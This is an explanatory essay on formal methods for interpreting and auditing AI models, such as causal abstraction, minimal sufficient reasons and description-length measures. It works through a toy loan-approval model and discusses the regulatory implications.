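The third method, *rewriting*, repeatedly replaces pieces of a diagram with equal pieces, as in algebra, until only the answer is left. For the refused applicant, we need only two facts about the boxes: "0 or 0" equals 0, and "x and 0" equals 0 for any x.

1. Start with the two boxes, and set D = 0 and H = 0.
2. The cushion box now outputs "0 or 0", so replace it with W = 0.
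3. The decision box now computes "I and 0", so replace it with the output 0 and let the income wire stop.
4. The result is Y = 0, and the lender refuses her.

We never used the fact that I = 1, so the argument proves that the lender refuses everyone who has neither low debt nor a home, whatever their income. Unlike SHAP's positive value for income, it also shows that her income made no difference to this refusal. To learn that a steady income is essential for other applicants, she would need another rewriting that starts from I = 0.

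The method also works on a published rule list that Tull and colleagues take from Rudin, which predicts whether someone will be arrested again. The list predicts an arrest for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. For a 22-year-old with two earlier offences, the second rule is enough to predict an arrest, so the wire for the person's sex drops out, as the wire for income did for the refused applicant.

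Rewriting becomes harder when only a model's inputs and outputs have a meaning. Tull and colleagues imagine a language model that decides on loans. It seems to rate employed homeowners as reliable and to approve reliable applicants. We still can't conclude that it will approve an employed homeowner, because it may not use the idea of reliability when it processes that application.

The conclusion would be easier to justify for an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and updates a single internal state. If "employed homeowner" leaves the network in nearly the same state as "reliable" does, we can replace one with the other, but we would also have to show that the difference doesn't grow as the network reads more words.

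Tull and colleagues call rewriting the most speculative of their methods. For decision trees and rule lists, it mostly means following an input through the model, which people could already do. For richer models, someone has to find useful equations after training, or train the model to satisfy them. Tull and colleagues say this has yet to be shown in practice, although they mention one trained quantum language model whose developers used similar equations to study it.

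### Reading a part from its place and from its behaviour

A model can have many diagrams and many interpretations. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a way to choose between them. They start from the same commuting condition, which they write as

I_S = I_C ∘ ·.

I_S interprets a part from its place in the structure. The functor · assigns the part its function, and I_C then interprets that function from its behaviour. Both routes must produce the same explanation.

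Looking at only the wiring or only the decisions can easily lead to mistakes. Someone who looks only at the wiring might call the lender's first box a "debt check" because the debt wire goes into it, and overlook that indebted homeowners pass. An explanation based only on the decisions would be the same for the two-box diagram and the three-weight model, because their answers always agree, so it would be only behaviourally faithful.

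The commuting condition alone doesn't make an explanation informative. "This box is a mathematical function" is a consistent explanation of every box and tells nobody anything. So Gauderis and colleagues add that a reader must be able to reconstruct each part's function from its explanation, with an error of at most ε:

d(f, I_C*(I_S(f))) ≤ ε for every part f.

In this formula, I_C* turns an explanation back into a function, and d measures how far that function is from the real one.

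Suppose a loan officer explains the cushion box by saying that a cushion means low debt. A reader would reconstruct W = D, which is wrong for indebted homeowners and right for the other three combinations of debt and housing. If all four combinations count equally, the error is 1/4, and the explanation fails at a tolerance of 0.1. But users may choose which cases to count. If they count the bank's applicants, and 2% of those are indebted homeowners, the error is 0.02 and the explanation passes. A regulator who adopted this test would need to specify the population as well as the tolerance, or a bank could meet the standard while misinforming a small group of applicants about their own applications.

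Gauderis and colleagues also claim that an explanation that recovers each part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true if ε is 0, but small errors can grow. In the credit agency example, rounding 0.2 to 0 creates an error of 0.2 in the agency's part and none in the bank's part, yet the combined explanation gives the opposite of the bank's decision for everyone with neither advantage. An auditor would therefore have to check the combined explanation too, or prove that errors in this system stay small.

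### Measuring simplicity in bits

Among the explanations that are faithful enough, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the simplest. They borrow a principle from statistics called *minimum description length*, which measures how many bits it takes to communicate something. The length of a description of what a model does has two parts:

description length = complexity of the explanation + information needed to correct it.

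The second part measures the loss of faithfulness. "The bank approves everyone with a steady income" is a short explanation of the toy lender, but it is wrong about one of the eight kinds of applicant. Correcting it takes about 3 bits, the number needed to pick out one case from eight. "A steady income and either low debt or a home" is longer but needs no correction.

If we only minimised the total, a short explanation with a few errors might be chosen. Gauderis and colleagues therefore set a minimum faithfulness first, then look for the least complex explanation that reaches it. This works better for lending because the short explanation is wrong only about our refused applicant, who needs an explanation most.

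Nobody knows how to count the bits in a person's understanding of a model, so the paper uses an upper limit that is easier to work with. It adds up the bits needed to describe how the model's parts are connected, describe each part's function, and relate those functions to human concepts. The first two make up the *representation complexity*, which someone can calculate from the model after choosing a code. The third is the *interpretation complexity*, which depends on the reader.

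A *compressive refinement* redraws a model to lower its representation complexity without changing its outputs. Suppose the lender's software checks for a steady income and low debt, then for a steady income and a home, and approves the applicant if either check succeeds. This rule, (I and D) or (I and H), takes three boxes, and the income wire has to split to reach two of them. Since both checks require a steady income, the software could test for it once. The rule becomes I and (D or H), which takes two boxes and gives the same decision for all eight combinations of inputs. The new diagram also has a wire W that carries the result of (D or H), and income doesn't influence this wire. In the old diagram, income affected everything except the inputs D and H.

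We can estimate the saving with the bit counts from an example by Gauderis and colleagues. They count 16 bits for each box or wire and, judging by their totals, for each split. A yes-or-no function of two inputs takes another 4 bits, one for each combination of inputs.

| Diagram | Boxes | Wires and splits | Bits for wiring | Bits for functions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (I and D) or (I and H) | 3 | 7 | 160 | 12 | 172 |
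| I and (D or H) | 2 | 5 | 112 | 8 | 120 |
| One box that lists all eight answers | 1 | 4 | 80 | 8 | 88 |

The last row shows a problem with this measure, which rates a single box with no visible structure as the best diagram. Such a box is close to what people mean by a black box. This result depends on the toy model's size. With thirty yes-or-no facts, a list of all the answers would take more than a billion bits, while a chain of 29 two-input boxes would take only 1,524. So for large models, the measure favors diagrams that show structure if the model has any.

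For the toy lender, only interpretation complexity can justify the two-box diagram. Under Gauderis and colleagues' *parsimony criterion*, a refinement gives a simpler explanation overall only if it saves at least as much in representation as it adds in interpretation. By the same reasoning in reverse, the two-box diagram takes 32 bits more to represent than the single box, so its parts have to be at least 32 bits easier to interpret. That seems plausible, since everyone knows what "and" and "or" mean, but we can't tell from the diagram how many bits this familiarity saves.

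Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to diagrams that people find easier, such as those with few connections. They prove that if the code always ranks diagrams in the same order as their readers would, every compressive refinement gives a simpler explanation. The proof is correct, but building such a code requires already knowing what readers find easy, which is most of what we want to find out.

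### From definitions to real models

The only calculation in the paper concerns an imaginary classifier that recognises an animal and its colour from 64 inputs. As a single box it takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three boxes reduces this to 1,824, and removing a wire that the colour part doesn't need reduces it to 1,744. The example shows how to count the bits, but in a real network the unnecessary wires aren't known in advance, and the paper leaves finding them automatically to future work.

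Exact diagrams of large models are possible, as Barbiero showed with the key components of Steerling-8B. But his notation doesn't include the maps to human terms that Tull et al. and Gauderis et al. define, so someone would have to add them before using the diagram in the same way.

Gauderis and colleagues also use their framework to compare methods researchers already apply to neural networks. The methods differ in how closely they must follow the original model's structure.

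| Method | Link to the original structure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | None | Differences between models that compute the same function in different ways |
| Studies of attention heads | Uses the parts that the architecture provides | Functions that several parts share |
| Transcoders, which are simpler substitutes for single parts | Each substitute has to match its part | Patterns that only appear across several parts |
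| Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features lead to an output | Only the behaviour of the whole has to match | What a particular original part does |
| Weight-sparse transformers, which engineers train to have few connections | None, because the method studies a new model | How any existing model works |

Researchers developed these methods before the framework, so their successes are not evidence that the framework works. But the comparison does explain why a method with more freedom to redraw a model can find simpler parts, but at the risk that those parts correspond less closely to the model that refused the applicant.

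## How can a structural explanation be tested?

Suppose the bank shows a court the two-box diagram, in which low debt or owning a home gives an applicant a cushion (W), and the bank approves anyone with a cushion and a steady income. The court wants to know whether the diagram describes the model that refused our applicant. It could ask whether people who know the diagram can predict the model's decisions, whether changes inside the model have the effects the diagram implies, or whether the facts the bank cites guaranteed a refusal. Researchers have formal versions of all three tests, and the toy lender is small enough for us to run them by hand.

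### Can a person predict the decisions?

The 2025 definition by Barbiero and colleagues, which calls a model interpretable for someone whose own reasoning always reaches the same result, amounts to a test of prediction. They write it as a diagram with two routes from an application to a decision in human terms. On one route, the model m processes the application x, and a translation τ puts the output into words. On the other, τ translates the application first, and a person then predicts the decision using her own reasoning, h. The two routes must always agree:

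τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every x.

For our applicant, the model turns (1, 0, 0) into 0, which means "refused". A loan officer who knows the rule and hears "steady income, high debt, no home" also predicts a refusal. The two routes agree for the other seven kinds of applicant too, so the diagram commutes. Barbiero and colleagues call this property *inference equivariance*.

A second officer never learned the rule. She gives applicants 2 points for a steady income, 1 for low debt and 1 for a home, and expects the bank to approve anyone with at least 3. She also gets all eight cases right, although her idea of what the bank does is different from the first officer's. The difference would show if the bank lowered the pass mark of its three-weight model from 2 to 1.25, so that a steady income was enough. The second officer could work out that people with low debt and a home but no steady income would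 now get loans too, because both combinations score 2 points in her scheme. She would be right, since low debt and a home total 1.75 in the bank's model. The first officer would have to start again because her rule contains no pass mark.

Someone who can predict a model's outputs perfectly may still not know how the model works. Barbiero and colleagues accept this in their 2026 paper on symmetries, calling the ability to predict outputs "essential (but not enough)".

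Checking predictions for every possible case can also take too long, as the 10-by-10 image showed, because each extra yes-or-no input doubles the number of cases. With just thirty yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant, an officer who answered one case a minute would need about 2,000 years. A regulator could test her on a random sample instead. If she predicts 300 decisions without a mistake, we can be about 95% confident that she would get no more than 1% of such cases wrong. But any errors she does make might all involve the same unusual kind of applicant.

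### Four symmetries

The 2026 paper adds three requirements to deal with these problems. It calls all four requirements *symmetries*, meaning properties that still hold after a certain kind of change, such as a translation into human terms.

| Symmetry | What it requires | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The person can predict the model's outputs | Both officers pass |
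| Information invariance | A smaller set of variables keeps everything that matters for the output | I and W can replace I, D and H |
| Concept-closure invariance | The model's terms cover the same things as the person's | Fails if "low debt" means under 10,000 to the model and under 5,000 to the officer |
| Structural invariance | The model belongs to a class the person can reason about | Passes for an officer who thinks in points, because a points score can reproduce the rule |

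Information invariance is supposed to make checking practical. If the decision depends only on I and W, an officer has four cases to predict instead of eight. However, she could predict all four correctly even if the cushion box mishandled some homeowners, so somebody has to check that box too. It has four more cases, so the total is again eight. Larger models can be checked box by box with far fewer checks than the whole table would need. If a model combined thirty facts through a chain of 29 two-input boxes, an auditor could check every box in 116 steps, compared with more than a billion for the whole table.

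Barbiero and colleagues (2025) prove that a check can take fewer steps than the full table only if a smaller set of variables contains everything relevant to the output and the translation of those variables is sound. If a model has no such set, the check can't be shortened in this way.

To define a sound translation, they first define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with a set of objects. The objects are exactly those that fit all the descriptions, and the descriptions are exactly those that are true of all the objects. A translation is sound if it changes the words but keeps the objects. "Low debt" fails in the table because an applicant who owes 7,000 belongs to the model's concept but not to the officer's, so the officer would mispredict the decision on that applicant even with perfect reasoning.

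Structural invariance depends on how the person thinks. Suppose a lender approved only people who had either low debt or a home, but not both. An officer who can only add up points could not reproduce that rule. Each advantage must add points, because it is enough for approval by itself, so an applicant with both would score higher than an applicant with one and would also be approved. The paper uses a probabilistic version of this rule to show that a model can be interpretable for a researcher but not for a student.

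This still doesn't distinguish our two officers, because the lender's rule belongs to both of their classes. The paper treats a model as the probabilities it assigns to each output, so two models that always give the same answers count as the same model. Distinguishing the officers requires another kind of test, one that examines what happens between the application and the answer.

### From requirements to measurements

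Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn these ideas into quantities a developer can measure. They start from a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, and derive three symmetries instead of four, with prediction no longer a separate one. The model's concepts must move in the same direction as the user's, its output must not change unless one of those concepts changes, and the output must depend on the concepts in a way the user can follow. For each symmetry, they give a score for how badly a model violates it and a design that satisfies it.

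Barbiero and colleagues tested the first requirement on the concept "red". They made a series of increasingly red copies of an image of a handwritten digit and had three vision-language models judge the redness. All three departed significantly from the true order, and two of them sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places. One of the two, Moondream2, evidently had the information needed to order the images correctly. When they used the model's own image encoder to match each image to the nearest of a series of ordered examples, they recovered the correct order without any retraining.

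The score for the second requirement uses gradients. For a model with a single output f, it comes down to

violation = 1 − (squared length of the part of f's gradient that the concepts account for) / (squared length of the whole gradient).

A violation score of 0 means that the concepts account for every small change in the output, and 1 means that they account for none. Suppose a bank's model adds 2 points for every thousand in savings and 1 point for every kilometre that the applicant lives from the town centre. If the bank's explanation mentions only savings, the violation score is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If the bank records savings in tens of thousands, the same model adds 20 points per unit of savings, and the violation score drops to 1 − 400/401, or about 0.002. A regulator who set a limit on this score would also have to fix the units, because otherwise the bank could change them to hide its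 use of the applicant's address.

Barbiero and colleagues applied the measure to the written reasoning of Qwen2.5, a language model, and got violations above 0.8. They conclude that the information behind the next word is largely independent of what the reasoning contains. The result would be stronger if they had also edited the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed, because a gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes, and edits to a sentence can be much larger. For Steerling-8B, the language model built around concepts, about 500 of its roughly 33,000 supervised concepts were enough to bring the violation below 0.1. That is still too many for a person to inspect, and when Barbiero and colleagues cut the model to 16 concepts, its predictions got worse.

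A developer can add the violation scores to the training objective, but the model will then satisfy the requirements only approximately, and only on data like its training data. Alternatively, she can choose an architecture that satisfies them for every input. Barbiero and colleagues trained several small language models on simple stories with 623 concepts and compared them. A model that predicted words from concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a *residual*, a second component that can use any other information, closed most of the gap. In their preferred design, the residual cannot influence how the concept part learns, so a developer can switch the residual off after training and leave the concept part intact.

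The results don't quite support their conclusion that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". With the residual switched off, the preferred model did about as badly as the one that used concepts alone, so most of its fluency came from the component that nobody can interpret. The design does improve control, since changing a concept had about twice as much effect on the output as in a model with an unrestricted residual.

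### Swapping values inside the model

Prediction cannot distinguish the two-box lender from the earlier three-box version, which checks (I and D) or (I and H). Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out a theory that can. A simple diagram is a *causal abstraction* of a complicated model if changes inside the model have the effects that the diagram implies. To apply the idea, a researcher first assigns a group of the model's inner parts to each inner wire of the diagram, without using any part twice, and may leave some parts out. She then carries out *interchange interventions*:

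1. Run the model on one applicant, the source, and record the values of the parts assigned to a wire.
2. Run the model on another applicant, the base, but overwrite those parts with the recorded values.
3. Make the same swap in the diagram.
4. Compare the two outputs.

Our refused applicant (1, 0, 0) is the base, and the source is someone with low debt but no steady income and no home (0, 1, 0). The source has a cushion, so W = 1. In the two-box model, copying W into our applicant's run gives "1 and 1", her income and the source's cushion, so the lender approves her, although it would normally refuse both people.

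In the three-box model, both inner boxes require a steady income, so both output 0 for the source. Even if we copy this whole hidden layer into our applicant's run, the last box computes "0 or 0" and the lender still refuses her. The models agree on all eight ordinary applications but disagree in this test.

We can repeat this for all 64 pairs of base and source. The share of swaps on which the diagram and the model agree is called the *interchange intervention accuracy*. If we use the two-box diagram to explain the three-box model and assign both inner boxes to W, they agree on 40 of the 64 swaps, or 62.5%. No other way of reading those boxes would make the diagram fit the model, because five of the eight kinds of applicant produce two zeros in the hidden layer, and only some of those five have a cushion.

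The bank has to be careful with the compressive refinement from the previous section, which turned the three-box model into the two-box one. The new diagram is easier to explain, but it describes the rewritten software. If the bank still runs the old version, the court has a correct account of a model that the bank doesn't use.

The three-weight model has no cushion box, but it computes 1 × D and 0.75 × H. We can assign both products to W and read W as 1 if either is above 0. Copying them from (0, 1, 0) into our applicant's run gives 1.25 + 1 + 0 = 2.25, so the model approves her, as the diagram implies. The diagram gives the right output for all 64 swaps. The model adds where the diagram uses "or", so the match holds only at this level of detail. But it goes beyond agreement on outputs and justifies telling a loan officer that debt and home ownership work together as a cushion.

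Geiger and colleagues give the example of a task with four shapes in two pairs, where the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. They built a small neural network by hand to solve it by comparing the shapes in each pair and then comparing the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and more than 530,000 ways to combine a base with two sources. They used code to confirm that the network and this simple procedure agree in every case. Trained networks are harder to test because the relevant information may be spread over many neurons. To find it, researchers first rotate the network's internal values into a new coordinate system meant to line up with that information.

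### When too many explanations pass

More than one explanation can get a perfect score. The short decision tree also passes every swap on the three-weight model. This time we group the products for income and debt, and read their sum as "approve", "refuse" or "ask about a home". Sums of 0 and 1 mean refuse, 1.25 means ask, and 2.25 means approve. In one diagram the model combines debt with home ownership first, and in the other it combines income with debt first. Both diagrams are right about all 64 swaps because the model adds three numbers, and the total is the same however we group them.

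In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in real but tiny networks, trained on toy tasks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several sets of parts reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single set had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also reached perfect interchange accuracy on the same network, and one algorithm could match several places in it.

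*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies the question in pre-trained language models from three families, and tests every subset of the neurons that an explanation would name. One experiment disables neurons in two ways, by setting them to zero and by replacing their values with values from another input. The results for the same neurons disagreed completely. The toy lender shows how this can happen. For an approved applicant, setting W to 0 always turns the approval into a refusal, which makes the cushion look indispensable. Replacing W with the value for a randomly chosen kind of applicant does so only a quarter of the time, because six of the eight kinds have a cushion.

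A more serious worry is that the test might accept anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible translation of a network's inner values, however complicated, they can match any algorithm to any network. The theorem has five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
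- Every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- Every layer can produce every possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The translation can do the algorithm's work itself. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a complicated enough translation can compute W from it, make the swap, and choose new inner values that lead to the right output, even if the network never used W. This doesn't work for the three-box lender, whose hidden layer discards information and so violates the second condition. Sutter and colleagues argue that large language models come close to meeting that condition.

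Their experiments suggest that this is a practical problem too. On the task with two pairs, a flexible translation reached over 80% interchange accuracy on networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. They also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Only the two larger models learned to do this, yet the translation matched a sensible algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

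Even with the flexible translation, one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the first task stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. They think the translation was too small. The theorem also guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

The usual defence is to allow only simple translations, such as the rotations above. These did much worse on untrained models and improved as the models learned the task, as they should in a useful test. But they can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, no pre-trained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly, although smaller networks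 had done so. This is some reassurance, but it could simply mean that researchers had mostly looked for variables stored linearly.

An auditor can at least run a control. If the bank's explanation scores 98% on the trained model, the auditor should apply the same procedure to a copy with random parameters. If the copy also scores 98%, the score is almost no evidence of how the bank makes decisions.

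### Facts that guarantee the decision

Our applicant wants to know which facts about her were enough for a refusal, and she may not care how the model groups its products. We can use logic to identify those facts exactly. An *abductive explanation*, or minimal sufficient reason, is a set of facts from an application that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, and that no longer does so if we remove any fact from the set. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives the definition for neural networks, following earlier work by Ignatiev and colleagues.

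To find one, start with all the facts and try to drop them one at a time:

1. Drop I = 1. With high debt and no home, the lender refuses people with or without a steady income, so the fact can go.
2. Drop D = 0. Someone with a steady income, low debt and no home gets a loan, so the fact has to stay.
3. Drop H = 0. An indebted homeowner with a steady income gets a loan, so this fact has to stay too.

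The reason for the refusal is therefore D = 0 and H = 0. Income is irrelevant, as it was when we rewrote the diagram. An auditor can confirm the guarantee in one line from the three-weight model's formula, because the highest total without low debt or a home is 1.25, which is less than 2.

Some decisions have more than one minimal reason. Suppose a man has no steady income, high debt and no home. Trying to remove income from the reason first leaves "high debt and no home", while trying to remove debt first leaves "no steady income". Both reasons are correct, so a bank could choose which one to give him by changing which fact it tries to remove first.

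The choice matters to him. If the bank tells him "high debt and no home", he gets the same reason as our applicant. She could get a loan by paying off her debts, but he would be refused again after paying off his. A sufficient reason guarantees the decision but doesn't show what would reverse it, so a bank that wants to help people has to add a counterfactual.

Each step is difficult to check for a large neural network, because the auditor must show that no possible applicant with the remaining facts gets a different decision. Ignatiev and colleagues write the network as linear constraints on yes-or-no and continuous variables, then use a solver to search for a counterexample. If there is none, the auditor can drop the fact. According to *Slice and Explain* (2026), the resulting rule guarantees the same prediction, unlike the output of most explanation methods. But a neural network can encode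 any logical formula, so in general this search is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution, and its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Joao Marques-Silva, one of the founders of this approach, writes in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) that scalability has been a major limitation from the beginning. He reports significant progress from explanations that hold only within a certain distance of the case. Apart from the effect of the number of input features, finding such an explanation is about as hard as deciding whether small changes to an input can alter a model's output, a problem for which researchers already have tools.

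A local guarantee is weaker and can even be empty. Suppose we allow only one fact about the man to change. No single change gets him a loan, so the method can drop every fact, leaving a minimal reason that contains nothing. This reason correctly implies that he would be refused whichever single fact changed, but he could hardly use it to contest the decision.

*Categorical Explaining Functors* (Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues, 2025) lists further limits of formal explanations. These explanations can be too long to read, apply only to classification, and usually assume that every combination of inputs is possible. If a form asks for both age and years in work, the solver will include the case of a 20-year-old who has worked for thirty years. The explanation may then need extra facts just to rule out the effect of such impossible cases.

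### Rules that hold together

The *explaining functor*, which Fioravanti and colleagues propose in the same paper, turns the parts of a model into yes-or-no rules by rounding. They call the previous section's condition for doing this safely *coherence*. If δ rounds every value to 0 or 1, a part f passes when

δ(f(x)) = δ(f(δ(x))) for every x.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1 on low debt and on home equity, adds the two scores, and approves anyone with a total of 0.5 or more. It refuses an applicant who scores 0.2 and 0.2, for a total of 0.4, and approves another who scores 0.2 and 0.4, for a total of 0.6. If each score is rounded at 0.5, both applicants are described as having "high debt and no home equity". If the lender gives that description as its reason for the refusal, the reason also applies to the applicant it approved. An ombudsman could find such contradictions without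 inspecting the model, by searching the lender's files for people with the same description and opposite decisions.

Finding no contradictions in the files doesn't prove that the rules are coherent, but if each part is proved coherent, the whole is too. Suppose f feeds into g and both are coherent. Rounding f's inputs doesn't change its rounded output, and rounding f's output before it enters g doesn't change g's rounded output. Rounding the original inputs therefore doesn't change the final rounded result, so the combined system is coherent. If a credit agency and a bank each prove that their own part is coherent, nobody has to test the two together. Fioravanti and colleagues had already proved this in their March 2025 preprint. The two benchmarks in the later paper are still synthetic.

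A coherent set of rules can still be crude. If the lender's part always gave the same output, it would pass the coherence test whatever the rounding. Coherence means that the rules accurately describe the rounded decisions, but the bank still has to show that the rounding keeps the distinctions applicants care about.

### Matching the test to the claim

These tests support different claims, and they are useful to different people.

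| Test | What a pass establishes | Who can use it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A person's expectations match the model's decisions | Loan officers, and managers who train them | The model may work in another way |
| Interchange interventions | Changes inside the model have the effects the diagram implies | Engineers, and auditors with access to the inner values | Other diagrams may pass too, especially with flexible translations |
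| Minimal sufficient reason | The facts cited guarantee the decision | Applicants, and courts that hear their complaints | Changing those facts may not reverse the decision |
| Coherence of rules | Yes-or-no rules for the parts combine correctly | Auditors of systems that several companies built | The rules may be too crude |

A single letter can contain several of these claims. "We refused you because of your high debt and lack of a home" is true only if those two facts together are a sufficient reason for the refusal. "Either low debt or a home would have changed the decision" can be checked by running the model twice more. "Our system treats debt and home ownership as a financial cushion" is a claim about inner steps, so an expert would have to swap values inside the model to check it. A bank that sent this letter while running the three-box software would pass the first two checks and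 fail the third.

That failure would not harm most applicants, because all eight decisions are the same. It could matter to the court in Vienna. If the court decides that Dun & Bradstreet must describe its model's inner steps, the court's expert would need access to the model's internal values, not just permission to run it.

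## What do formal accounts leave unsolved?

A diagram of a model could pass every test in the previous section and still be of little help to the refused applicant. It might be too long for her to follow, or its labels might misdescribe the model's parts. The bank's model might also be too large for anyone to diagram. Even a perfect diagram would not show her who is responsible for the refusal or whether the bank's reasons were good.

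### Does a complex model rule out a short explanation?

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a model by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the same output for every input. Switching to another programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, whatever the model. The measure depends only on a model's answers, so the toy lender's three-weight model and its two-box and three-box versions are all equally complex. A network with billions of parameters might count as simple if some short program gave the same answers. We usually couldn't tell, because no general method can find the shortest program.

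Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model. Rao proves that if the explanation's shortest program is shorter than the model's by more than a fixed margin, the explanation must be wrong about at least one input. If an explanation were always right, its program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could be no longer than the explanation's. This formalizes Rudin's point that a perfect explanation could replace the model it explains.

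Rao argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error. If nobody restricts capabilities, some models will be too complex for anyone to understand, and any explanation of them that is simple enough to understand will be wrong about something. Regulators would have to limit how complex models can be, tolerate some errors or stop requiring understandable explanations.

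But an explanation that is wrong in some cases can still be right in nearly all of them. Suppose a model takes in thirty yes-or-no facts and follows the lender's rule, except for 1,000 exceptions scattered at random among the billion or so possible applications. Listing the exceptions takes more than 21,000 bits, so the model is far more complex than the rule. Yet someone who knows only the rule will be wrong about fewer than one possible application in a million. Rao writes that the error becomes non-negligible as the gap in complexity grows, but the theorem cited for this guarantees only one wrong answer, however large the gap. So the trilemma holds if "negligible" means that nobody ever gets a wrong explanation, but it does not rule out short explanations that are almost always right.

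Some models have no good short explanation. A rule with random answers has no pattern to describe, and there are too few short programs to approximate every possible rule. For rules that take thirty yes-or-no facts as input, Rao's counting argument implies that nearly every random rule needs a program of more than 190 million bits to get three quarters of the cases right. (Rao states a much higher limit, just under the length of the full table of answers, but that can't be correct because a program of that length could store nearly the whole table.) A bank's model is unlikely to be like this if it works. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, a model that handles new cases well has picked up regularities in its data, and those regularities make a shorter description possible.

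The length of a description can also depend on the number of inputs. One general way to describe a smoothly varying model is to divide the inputs into a grid and list the output for each cell. With ten steps per input, three inputs need 1,000 cells and thirty inputs need 10^30. Real applicants occupy only a small part of such a grid, since income, rent and savings tend to rise together. Rao shows that the length of the description then depends on how many ways the data vary independently. If data with 1,000 measurements lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 rather than 1,000.

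The best reply to the trilemma is that an applicant mostly needs an explanation of one decision. If an application consists of thirty yes-or-no facts, thirty possible applicants differ from her in just one. The bank can run its model on all of them and record the answers in thirty bits, which show without error which single changes would have got her the loan. This works even if the model's behaviour elsewhere is random. Rao proves more generally that explaining a model near individual cases is, on average, never harder than explaining all of it at once. A further claim, that such explanations stay short even for large neighbourhoods, doesn't hold in general, because a large enough neighbourhood includes every case.

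This greatly weakens the regulatory reading. The GDPR's right to an explanation, Article 86 of the AI Act and American credit law all concern individual decisions. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may be contradictory because it requires high-risk systems to be both transparent and accurate. But Article 13 requires that the people who use a system be able to interpret its output, which doesn't take a simple substitute for the whole model. The theorem matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether the bank applies the same rule to everyone. If the model is too complex, she has to accept a rule with exceptions, or the bank has to use a simpler model.

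Program length is also a poor measure of how easily people understand a model, although Rao presents it as the least mental effort needed to do so. Anyone can look up a name in a long list of 1,000 exceptions, but a short program can produce results that nobody can predict without running it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that compressing a file doesn't obviously make it easier to understand. A regulator would therefore need separate evidence about what people can understand before using the theorem to set a limit on complexity.

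### Where do the human concepts come from?

The formal frameworks need a translation between the model's terms and a person's. In their paper on symmetries, Barbiero and colleagues fix this translation before they test anything, while Tull and colleagues leave it to whoever needs the explanation. In practice, somebody has to produce the labels if, for example, the bank wants a part of its model to stand for "financial cushion".

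| Source of the concept | What the bank does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | Staff mark which past applicants had a cushion, and the bank trains one part of the model to predict the mark | Staff may have been readier to see a cushion in people from richer areas, so the part learns about areas too |
| A probe, which is a small classifier trained on another model's inner values | The probe learns to tell from those values who had a cushion | The values may contain this information without the model ever using it |
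| An automatic search for patterns in the inner values | Someone reads applications in which a pattern is strong, and names it | The applications may have something else in common |

The search in the last row depends on human assumptions. A common tool for it, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's internal values into many simpler patterns. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using it means assuming that only a few concepts are active at a time and that their effects simply add up. If a network stores a concept in some other way, the tool may miss the concept or break it into pieces.

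Naming a pattern from examples is risky even when the pattern is real. The wire W in the two-box lender is 1 for anyone with low debt or a home. If 2% of applicants with W = 1 are indebted homeowners, someone who reads twenty applications with W = 1 has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no indebted homeowners, in which case she would probably label the wire "low debt".

Similar mistakes happen with real networks. A *neuron* is a small unit that computes a single number from its inputs. In the language models discussed here, that number scales a fixed contribution to the model's internal state. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in texts about the Gospel writer John. An automated description of when this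 neuron is active doesn't mention John. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would see two unrelated subjects, but its contribution is the same in both.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron for the Titanic that also seemed to have unrelated functions. Often it was detecting that the next word was "boat", which the labelling tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

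Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for saying that a network's inner values represent a property. The values must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and copying the values into another case must make the model treat that case as if it had the property. The second condition rules out the probe's mistake, but the wrong label "low debt" would still pass all three. W is closely correlated with low debt, the lender relies on W, and copying W from someone with low debt into our applicant's run gets her approved. To find out that the label is wrong, an auditor has to look specifically at indebted homeowners.

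A label is a factual claim that somebody can check. The applicant often doesn't need labels, because the bank can explain a refusal in the words on her application form.

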